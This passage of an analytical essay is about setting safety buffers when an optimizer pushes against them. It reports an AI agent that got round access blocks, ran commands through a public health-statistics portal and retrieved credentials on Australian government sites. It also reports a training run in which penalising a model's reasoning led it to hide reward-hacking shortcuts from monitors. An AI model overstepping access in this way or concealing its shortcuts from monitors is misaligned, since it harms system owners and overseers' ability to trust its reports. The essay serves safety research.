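- **Bits don't measure harm.** A four-digit PIN is only 13.3 bits, and the answer to "delete everything?" is one bit, but a harmless photograph can be millions. A 20-bit tolerance would let the PIN out and stop the photograph.
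- **The total depends on how somebody adds it up.** Critch leaves open whether to average over time or take the maximum. An intrusion of 100,000 bits in one moment out of a million averages only 0.1 bits per moment.
- **A low flow doesn't show that a door is locked.** If nobody has tried an unprotected entrance, no information has passed through it.

The definition also misses attacks that use a permitted input. If an attacker types a malicious command into a public form, the command is part of P, so it adds nothing to infiltration as long as all its influence passes through the form. Critch partly answers this by saying that crossing a boundary violates it only if the crossing goes against the system's own way of making decisions. For example, two single-celled organisms that both open up to exchange DNA cross each other's boundaries without violating them. But a server that runs a malicious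 command is following its program, even though its owners would have refused. To count this as a violation, someone has to decide that the owners' decision matters and find out what it would have been.

These boundaries can also be vague. One commenter on the post noted that a child has no boundaries before conception and asked at what age it has acquired full ones. Another, Scott Garrabrant, expected some parts of a boundary to seem controlled by both sides or by neither.

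### No agreed distance

Load, biomass and altitude are each measured on a single scale. A load of 900 kg is closer to a limit of 1,000 kg than a load of 800 kg is, so we can set a trigger at a chosen distance from the limit. Whether an agent is "crossing into what belongs to another" depends on several things at once: whether the owner consented, whether there was a lock, what the access was for, what the agent read and what it changed.

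Suppose one agent uses a password from a colleague's notes to read a single harmless file, and another sends a public form so many requests that the form slows down for everybody. The first agent scores 8 out of 10 for doubtful permission and 1 for damage, and the second scores 2 and 7. Which one is closer to the limit depends on how the two scores are weighted, and no measurement can show which weights are right. With equal weights, both agents score 4.5. The first is closer if permission carries 70% of the weight (5.9 against 3.5), and the second is closer if damage does (5.5 against 3.1).

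Courts face the same difficulty and sometimes respond by ignoring most of the dimensions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database didn't break the federal computer-crime law, because he was entitled to use the database and the law doesn't prohibit using permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but didn't decide whether a written policy can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

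A developer can avoid choosing weights by setting a separate trigger on each dimension and requiring the agent to satisfy all of them. The reply to the regress still works without a scale, because it needs only clearly safe cases, and an action is clearly safe if it is clearly safe in every respect.

### An open port, a shared password and a public form

Suppose a developer tells an agent to find some health statistics and stay out of other people's systems. On one server, the agent finds an open port, a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections. It also finds a password that someone has shared and a form for requesting reports.

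| What the agent meets | Clearly allowed | Doubtful | Clearly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open port | Reading the public website behind it | Reading a database that the owner may have exposed by accident | Changing records in that database |
| Shared password | Using one that the owner issued for this task | Using one found in a public page or a colleague's notes | Using one that the agent stole |
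| Public form | Choosing from its menus and downloading the report | Requesting values that the menus don't offer | Sending text that makes the server run commands |

Each object appears in every column, so a rule such as "use open ports" or "avoid passwords" would put the line in the wrong place. A workable trigger would allow only the first column. The agent could use only public pages, the options they display, and passwords the owner had issued for the task. It could not change anything. It would keep to a fixed number of requests per minute, and stop and ask a person after any refusal. The cap on requests addresses a smaller sorites problem, in which one more request never seems to overload a server.

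This would forbid some harmless and useful work. Researchers often fetch the data behind a published chart directly, and websites block automated visitors for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent encountered versions of all three. According to a company statement quoted in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI intended its models to answer such questions from published statistics. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

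Anyone could use that portal without logging in. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) distinguishes between using the service as designed and reaching data or functions it was never meant to expose. The agent did the second through the portal's public interface. In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI's security team explained that the model needed no login because it had discovered that the server would run commands submitted through that interface, which the public uses to request reports.

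SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent as having "scaled the fence". Entering by the front gate is a closer comparison, because in Critch's terms the instructions arrived through the passive boundary. Infiltration could therefore have been zero, even though the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

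Nobody needs a theory of vagueness to classify this. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that its models used the sites "in ways they were not authorised to". The agent's behaviour on three other Australian sites is harder to place:

- A public crime map in New South Wales supplies credentials to each visitor's browser. A model made requests through the map and received system settings and logs. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, describes this as using login credentials embedded in the map, which sounds much worse than OpenAI's wording for the same act.
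- Agents found an exposed access key to a reporting system in Victoria and retrieved survey totals. OpenAI called it "unclear" how much of this should have been accessible, since that depends on the agency's policies.
- At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get round access controls and failed. What they did download appears to have been public, so the outcome was harmless although the attempt was not.

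The Victorian case is borderline, and better logs wouldn't settle it if the agency's policy never covered exposed keys. A trigger that allowed only passwords issued for the task would have ruled it out without anyone having to decide whether it was allowed, but would also have blocked the collection of some survey totals that may have been permitted.

Early estimates of how far an agent went can also be wrong. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a statement on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

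The rule about refusals would probably have mattered most. The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) describes an agent that met repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. OpenAI needed a review of past runs, two months later, to judge whether the agent had gone too far. Software can detect a refused request when it happens, so a monitor that paused the run at the first block could have stopped the agent before it reached the Medicare portal.

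## What happens when an optimizer meets a buffer

An optimizer whose score improves as it nears the limit will go right up to the trigger, without the extra distance a cautious operator might leave. It also tends to keep options that look better than they are because of test errors. A wider buffer can make up for a lot of searching if very large errors are rare enough, but not if the optimizer learns to cause them.

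### The best permitted option is at the trigger

The factory with a mercury limit of 10 micrograms per litre has a trigger of 8.355. Removing mercury costs money, so its cheapest permitted choice is to treat the water until the measured concentration is exactly 8.355. Mathematicians call a constraint like this "binding". If a score f(x) always rises with x, and a rule requires x ≤ T, then the highest permitted score is at x = T. Lowering T lowers the optimizer's choice of x by the same amount, so x still equals T.

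The buffer still cuts the factory's chance of breaking the limit from about 50% to 5%. But if the factory's readings were spread evenly between zero and the trigger, its average chance would be only about 0.25%. An optimizer runs 20 times that risk while still following the rule. Accident records from operators who seldom go near a trigger therefore understate the risk from an operator who is always near it.

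Trained AI agents show the same behaviour. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect reward while keeping a "cost", such as the number of collisions, within a limit d. A common method trains it to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − d)

The training program raises the penalty weight λ while the agent's average cost is above the limit d and lowers it while the average cost is below d. An agent that is safer than the limit requires therefore gets a smaller penalty for taking risks, and its average cost drifts back up towards d.

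Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested this method in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Agents trained with the adjustable penalty averaged costs close to 25. A rival method meant to stay within the limit throughout training tended to exceed it.

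An agent with an average cost of 25 will exceed 25 in about half of its episodes if the costs vary symmetrically. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the developer wants 95% of episodes to stay under 25. Setting d to 25 − 1.645 × 10 = 8.55 would achieve this, even though the agent's average cost would stay close to the new limit. A buffer can therefore still work when an agent optimizes up to it, if the cost is measured correctly and its spread stays the same.

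Once training has settled, the weight λ is roughly the extra reward the agent could earn from one more unit of permitted cost. Economists call this a shadow price. A high λ is a warning sign that the agent has a lot to gain from getting round the constraint.

### Many tries against one margin

Measurement errors give an optimizer a second way past a buffer. Suppose a treatment process leaves exactly 10 micrograms of mercury in the water. It passes the factory's test only if the instrument reads at least 1.645σ too low, which happens 5% of the time. If the factory can try n such processes with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

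1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 100 tries, the chance that at least one process passes is 99.4%. To bring that chance back down to 5%, each process can have only a 0.051% chance of passing, so k must rise from 1.645 to 3.28.

The table shows how quickly k grows for three kinds of error with the same standard deviation. The double-exponential curve is the one that made such a difference to aircraft separation. The last column uses a heavier-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, in which doubling the size of a large error makes it only about eight times rarer.

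| Independent tries | Chance that one passes if k = 1.645 and errors are normal | k needed, normal errors | k needed, double-exponential errors | k needed, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.57 | 3.24 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.28 | 4.87 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.88 | 6.50 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 5.32 | 11.4 | 160 |

With normally distributed errors, going from 100 tries to a million widens the necessary buffer by only 62%, so a regulator who knew the number of tries could widen the buffer enough. With heavy-tailed errors, even 1,000 tries would require a trigger of 10 − 16 = −6 micrograms, which no factory could meet.

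These figures apply only if each try has its own error. If the instrument reads low by the same amount every time, 100 tries are no more likely than one to find a lucky error. But once someone discovers a shared error, every later design can use it. Volkswagen's engineers could pass the laboratory test without thousands of attempts because they knew what it didn't measure.

### The optimizer's curse

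*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when analysts choose the option with the highest estimated value, that option is worth less on average than its estimate. This happens even when the estimates are unbiased, because the highest one is more likely than the others to contain a large error in its favour.

*Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, which has three options, each worth zero. Each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person choosing should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The average rises to 1.54 with ten options, 2.51 with a hundred and 4.86 with a million. If the factory tested 100 processes that all left 10 micrograms of mercury, the lowest reading would average about 7.5, well below the trigger.

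The effect weakens when one option really is better than the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixes an error in their simulation and gives larger figures for disappointment. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, people choose the best of the three options 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. When the values are two standard deviations apart, people choose the best option 92% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.21, not 0.05.

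The remedy is to distrust surprisingly good results. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions that an overlapping article came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and that both used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method pulls each estimate towards what is typical of such options. If their true values have a mean of m₀ and a standard deviation of τ, and everything is normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

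m₀ + (reading − m₀) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Suppose treatment processes typically leave 12 micrograms, with τ and σ both equal to 1. A reading of 7.5 then gives a corrected estimate of 9.75, and the process has about a 36% chance of exceeding the limit of 10. The formula that ignores what is typical gives a chance of 0.6%.

The factory can calculate the corrected estimate even if nobody counted how many processes it tried, but it needs to know what the options were like before the search. An optimizer that learns from its earlier attempts may produce options unlike any of those, and then m₀ and τ no longer describe the new options.

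### When a wider buffer selects larger errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined what happens when errors are heavy-tailed. They were studying reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second model that has learned what people prefer. They write the score as

U = V + X

where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of being extremely large shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

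Suppose the error X in a score is heavy-tailed, the true quality V has much thinner tails, and the two are independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that if only answers scoring above a threshold are accepted, raising the threshold eventually makes them no better on average than answers chosen without any test. If the probability of large errors instead falls faster than any exponential, and true quality has no upper bound, raising the threshold improves the average quality of accepted answers without limit.

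A numerical example shows why. Here true quality is normally distributed, and quality and error both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The heavy-tailed errors follow the same Student's t curve as before.

| Score | Average true quality if errors are normal | Average true quality if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 10 is more likely to come from one rare, very large error than from high quality. An answer that scores 10 is therefore usually worse than one that scores 3. A developer who widened the buffer by demanding a higher score would select for larger errors.

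Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(P/Q) over the trained model's answers, where Q is the original probability of an answer and P is the new one. Kwa and colleagues show that this kind of buffer also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model had a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing an answer that the scoring model overrated by a million points. If training raises that chance to 1 in 100,000, the average score rises by 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. Restricting the model to the better half of its original answers would produce a divergence of 0.69, over 2,000 times as much.

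This has not necessarily happened in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two scoring models and found rewards that looked consistent with thin tails, although they could not search every possible answer. Capping the score would also remove the heavy tail, but a cap can hide differences that matter, such as the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one for an agent that trades shares.

Thin tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. If a test measures excellent and terrible answers exactly but is very noisy for mediocre ones, nearly all the highest scores will go to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why other researchers found that training too hard on a score lowered true quality, even though the scores seemed to have thin tails.

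### Optimized structures and small flaws

The British engineer Michael Thompson described a related danger in *Optimization as a generator of structural instability* (1972). He argued that a design optimized for strength can become unusually sensitive to small flaws.

A thin-walled column can fail by bowing along its whole length or by wrinkling in one of its walls. Suppose its calculated failure loads are 130 for bowing and 100 for wrinkling. The extra resistance to bowing doesn't make the column stronger overall, so an optimizer moves material until both loads are 115. The calculated strength rises by 15%, but each kind of failure can now make the other worse. A slight bow puts extra compression on one wall, which wrinkles early and loses stiffness, and this makes the column bow further.

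Tests support the argument. For *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues used software to design five aluminium panels, then compressed them until they collapsed. In every case, different kinds of buckling interacted significantly in the failure. In *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames by an asymptotic approach*, Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) explain that designing for the greatest stiffness or the lowest stress often produces slender parts that reach their critical loads together. Adding a minimum buckling load to the design rules doesn't reliably control how sensitive the structure is to flaws.

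The approximation that Ferrari and Sigmund use shows how much a tiny flaw can matter. For structures that buckle more easily in one direction than the other, it gives

peak load ≈ perfect load × (1 − 2√(|α|Δ))

Here Δ is the size of a flaw in the harmful direction, and α describes how the load changes just after buckling begins. One of their example frames has an α of about 0.38. A flaw of 0.001 lowers its peak load by 3.9%, and a flaw ten times as large lowers it by 12%. The loss grows with the square root of the flaw's size, so making the parts ten times more accurately cuts the loss by only about two-thirds.

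The size of a flaw may be the wrong thing to measure. In *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, Yang (2026) found that slightly changing the shape of a single dent can switch a thin cylinder to a different kind of buckling and abruptly change the load it can bear. An engineer who chose a buffer from the average size of dents would miss this effect.

Designers can account for geometric flaws during optimization, but the result still depends on what they optimize for. In *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025) optimized a dome made of struts, first for the highest average buckling load and then for a combination of high average and low variation. The second design's buckling load had 49% of the first design's standard deviation but only 65% of its average.

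Less variation in strength does not always make a structure safer. If the load is fixed, a reliability index is (average strength − load) divided by the standard deviation of strength. By this measure, the second dome is safer only when the load is below about 30% of the first dome's average strength. At higher loads, the first dome is safer because its extra strength outweighs the second's consistency. It would be better to score designs on their chance of failing under the load they will bear.

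Thompson's argument matters for buffers because engineers calibrated their safety factors on structures with spare strength that nobody had counted. An optimizer removes any reserve that doesn't contribute to its score, including reserves people relied on without knowing it.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally produced a similar result with an AI model. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch "reward hacking", which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google applied a penalty for such shortcuts to this reasoning as well.

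Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the outcome in a passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but solutions with features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

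Suppose the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse, and by the end its estimate would have been too low by a factor of about three. A wider buffer would not have caught this, because the model would have passed even if Google had set a trigger at half the original number of suspicious terms.

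This was one small run, and no production model came from it. But Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, and there the number of mentions stayed roughly constant. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

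A different penalty has had a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which researchers penalised open models for KL divergence from the original model. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but the reasoning they wrote appeared to be about solving the problem properly.

### Four assumptions behind the older buffers

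The older methods of choosing a buffer assumed that people had records of failures or near misses, that errors did not depend on what the operator wanted, that the limit stayed in one place, and that there was time to respond. These assumptions were not always true even in the methods' own fields, and AI's two kinds of limit do not meet them equally well.

| Assumption | Where it held best | Capability thresholds | Boundary constraints on agents |
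|---|---|---|---|
| Records of failures or near misses | Standard beams and aircraft heights | No catastrophes to learn from | Many attempts that software can log |
| Errors independent of the operator | Variation in steel and ordinary altimeter error | Only if developers don't train or select on the test | Only if training doesn't reward avoiding detection |
| A stable limit | The strength of a beam | Moves with new tools and new defences | Moves when owners change permissions |
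| Time to respond | Fish stocks, which usually decline over years | Months, and less as progress speeds up | Minutes or seconds |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that aviation's methods rest on long experience and a great deal of data. They say that accidents in modern aircraft have come from specifications that missed a hazard, never from engineers failing to check that a system met its specification. With AI, even that check is difficult, because it normally depends on understanding how the system works in every circumstance.

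With agents, developers can count every refused login and every attempt to get round a block, much as monitoring agencies count aircraft flying at the wrong height. Counting these near misses could reveal a rising risk long before a serious breach. Developers have no such count for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because they cannot let people try to build one and then record how close they came.

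The assumption of **independent errors** matters most, because without it σ describes only the errors from before the optimizer started to learn. It can fail during training, as it did at Google, or later if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Google's safety report covers both test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

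**A stable limit.** Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an AI system's risks change with further training, added tools and the setting in which people use it. The company that supplies the underlying model may also update it, and the system's owner has no control over that. A bridge owner, by contrast, would know if someone had replaced the girders. But fisheries scientists have dealt with moving limits for decades, so a moving limit alone doesn't rule out a buffer.

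A monitor that pauses an agent at the first refused request needs only a small buffer to cover the delay in responding. Delay is a bigger problem when people have to judge what a model did or when a laboratory study takes months.

### Fleets and designers optimize too

A reasonable objection is that buffers have always faced optimizers. Fishing fleets look for the most profitable legal place to fish, and companies look for the cheapest permitted design. If safety margins have often worked anyway, AI may differ from these optimizers only in degree.

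Structural design gives the objection some support. The formula for the strength of steel beams had an error of about 7%. Suppose software uses a formula with that error to compare 1,000 equally strong designs, with an independent error for each. The design that appears strongest will on average be about 20% weaker than calculated. If its mean strength was meant to be twice its mean load, its chance of failure rises from about 0.2% to about 2%. Ordinary design software can therefore use up much of a safety factor, even without AI.

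When errors are independent and have thin tails, the difference is one of degree. A regulator can count the tries and widen the buffer to match, and for normal errors, a million tries require a k of only 5.3. But a wider buffer doesn't solve the problem when errors have heavy tails or when an optimizer finds what the test misses.

People can also discover what a test misses, as Volkswagen did, but somebody usually has to know they are cheating. An engineer may refuse to write the software or may report the company, and a court can punish those who went along. At Google, the penalty pushed the model towards shortcuts it did not mention, although nobody wanted that result. A regulator who relies on conscience or fear of punishment to protect a buffer loses that protection when a training program, rather than a person, finds what the test misses.

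### Limiting the search

One remedy is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a set of actions considered fairly safe, such as those a human worker might take, with a probability for each. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the best one.

Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. If one in a million of a worker's possible plans would be disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of choosing a disastrous plan is at most 1 in 10,000, even if all the disastrous plans have excellent scores. A maximizer would always choose a disastrous plan if it scored best.

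A developer can therefore derive q from a tolerated chance, just as engineers derive k:

q = (chance of disaster in the original set) / (tolerated chance)

Unlike k, this q doesn't depend on the shape of the error curve, but using it lowers performance somewhat. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% of actions average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.86 for the best of a million actions. Part of that difference would have been measurement error anyway.

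Repetition weakens the guarantee. If each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, 10,000 independent plans have a 63% chance of including at least one. Applying the method to each step instead of the whole plan also weakens the guarantee, because choosing from the top 10% at each of ten steps can multiply the chance of a particular sequence by 10¹⁰.

The hardest part is finding a safe starting set. Human behaviour may provide one for booking travel or fixing a small bug, but not for tasks that no person has done. Competition is also a problem, because a developer that limits its search will get somewhat worse performance than one that doesn't. Quantilizers look most useful for agents doing routine work, which people have already done many times and where the last bit of performance doesn't matter much.

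### Keeping a test out of training

Developers can also use one group of tests to guide training and a separate group to decide whether the model has reached a trigger. If the second group never affects training, its errors should be closer to the accidental ones that the buffer formula assumes.

Keeping the score separate isn't always enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which researchers trained a small model on text puzzles and penalised certain words in its final answers, but not in its reasoning. The penalty could still affect the reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so rewarding the answers also strengthens that kind of reasoning.

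People can also optimize against a test without using it in training, by trying again until a model passes. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all exactly at the limit, and releases the first one that passes a sealed test. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Reducing each version's chance to about 0.25%, which requires a k of 2.8, would bring the overall chance back to 5%.

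Auditors can therefore simply ask how many versions a developer tested, including those it abandoned. An outside evaluator could also hold the test, report only whether the model passed, and replace the questions after a set number of attempts. Even a pass or fail result gives the developer some information, so the test becomes less reliable with repeated use.

### Putting the optimizer in the simulation

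Fisheries scientists test a catch rule by simulating the stock, the surveys and the fleet together, but their simulated fleets usually just catch their quota. Researchers could better test an AI buffer by including an optimizer that tries to get past it, in an artificial setting where they know the true answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did something close to this in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They let a large scoring model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized answers against the small models and checked them with the large one. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed a simple curve:

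true score = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The true score rises until d reaches a/(2b), then falls, and by a/b all the gain is gone. The small model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not know when to stop. In a setting like this, the developer could place a trigger below a/(2b), with a buffer for the uncertainty in a and b.

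Google's two training runs worked like this kind of test, although the first happened by accident. Developers could run such comparisons on purpose before they rely on a new monitor. They would train one model with the monitor in its score and another without, then use a separate check to count the violations the monitor misses in each.

The main weakness is that the simulated optimizer may be less capable than the real one. A small model might never find a flaw that a larger one would exploit, just as a short search is unlikely to find a rare error. A buffer's failure in a test is therefore stronger evidence than its success. If a small model gets past the buffer, developers should not trust it against a larger one. If the buffer holds, they can repeat the test with more searching and larger models to see how quickly the protection weakens.
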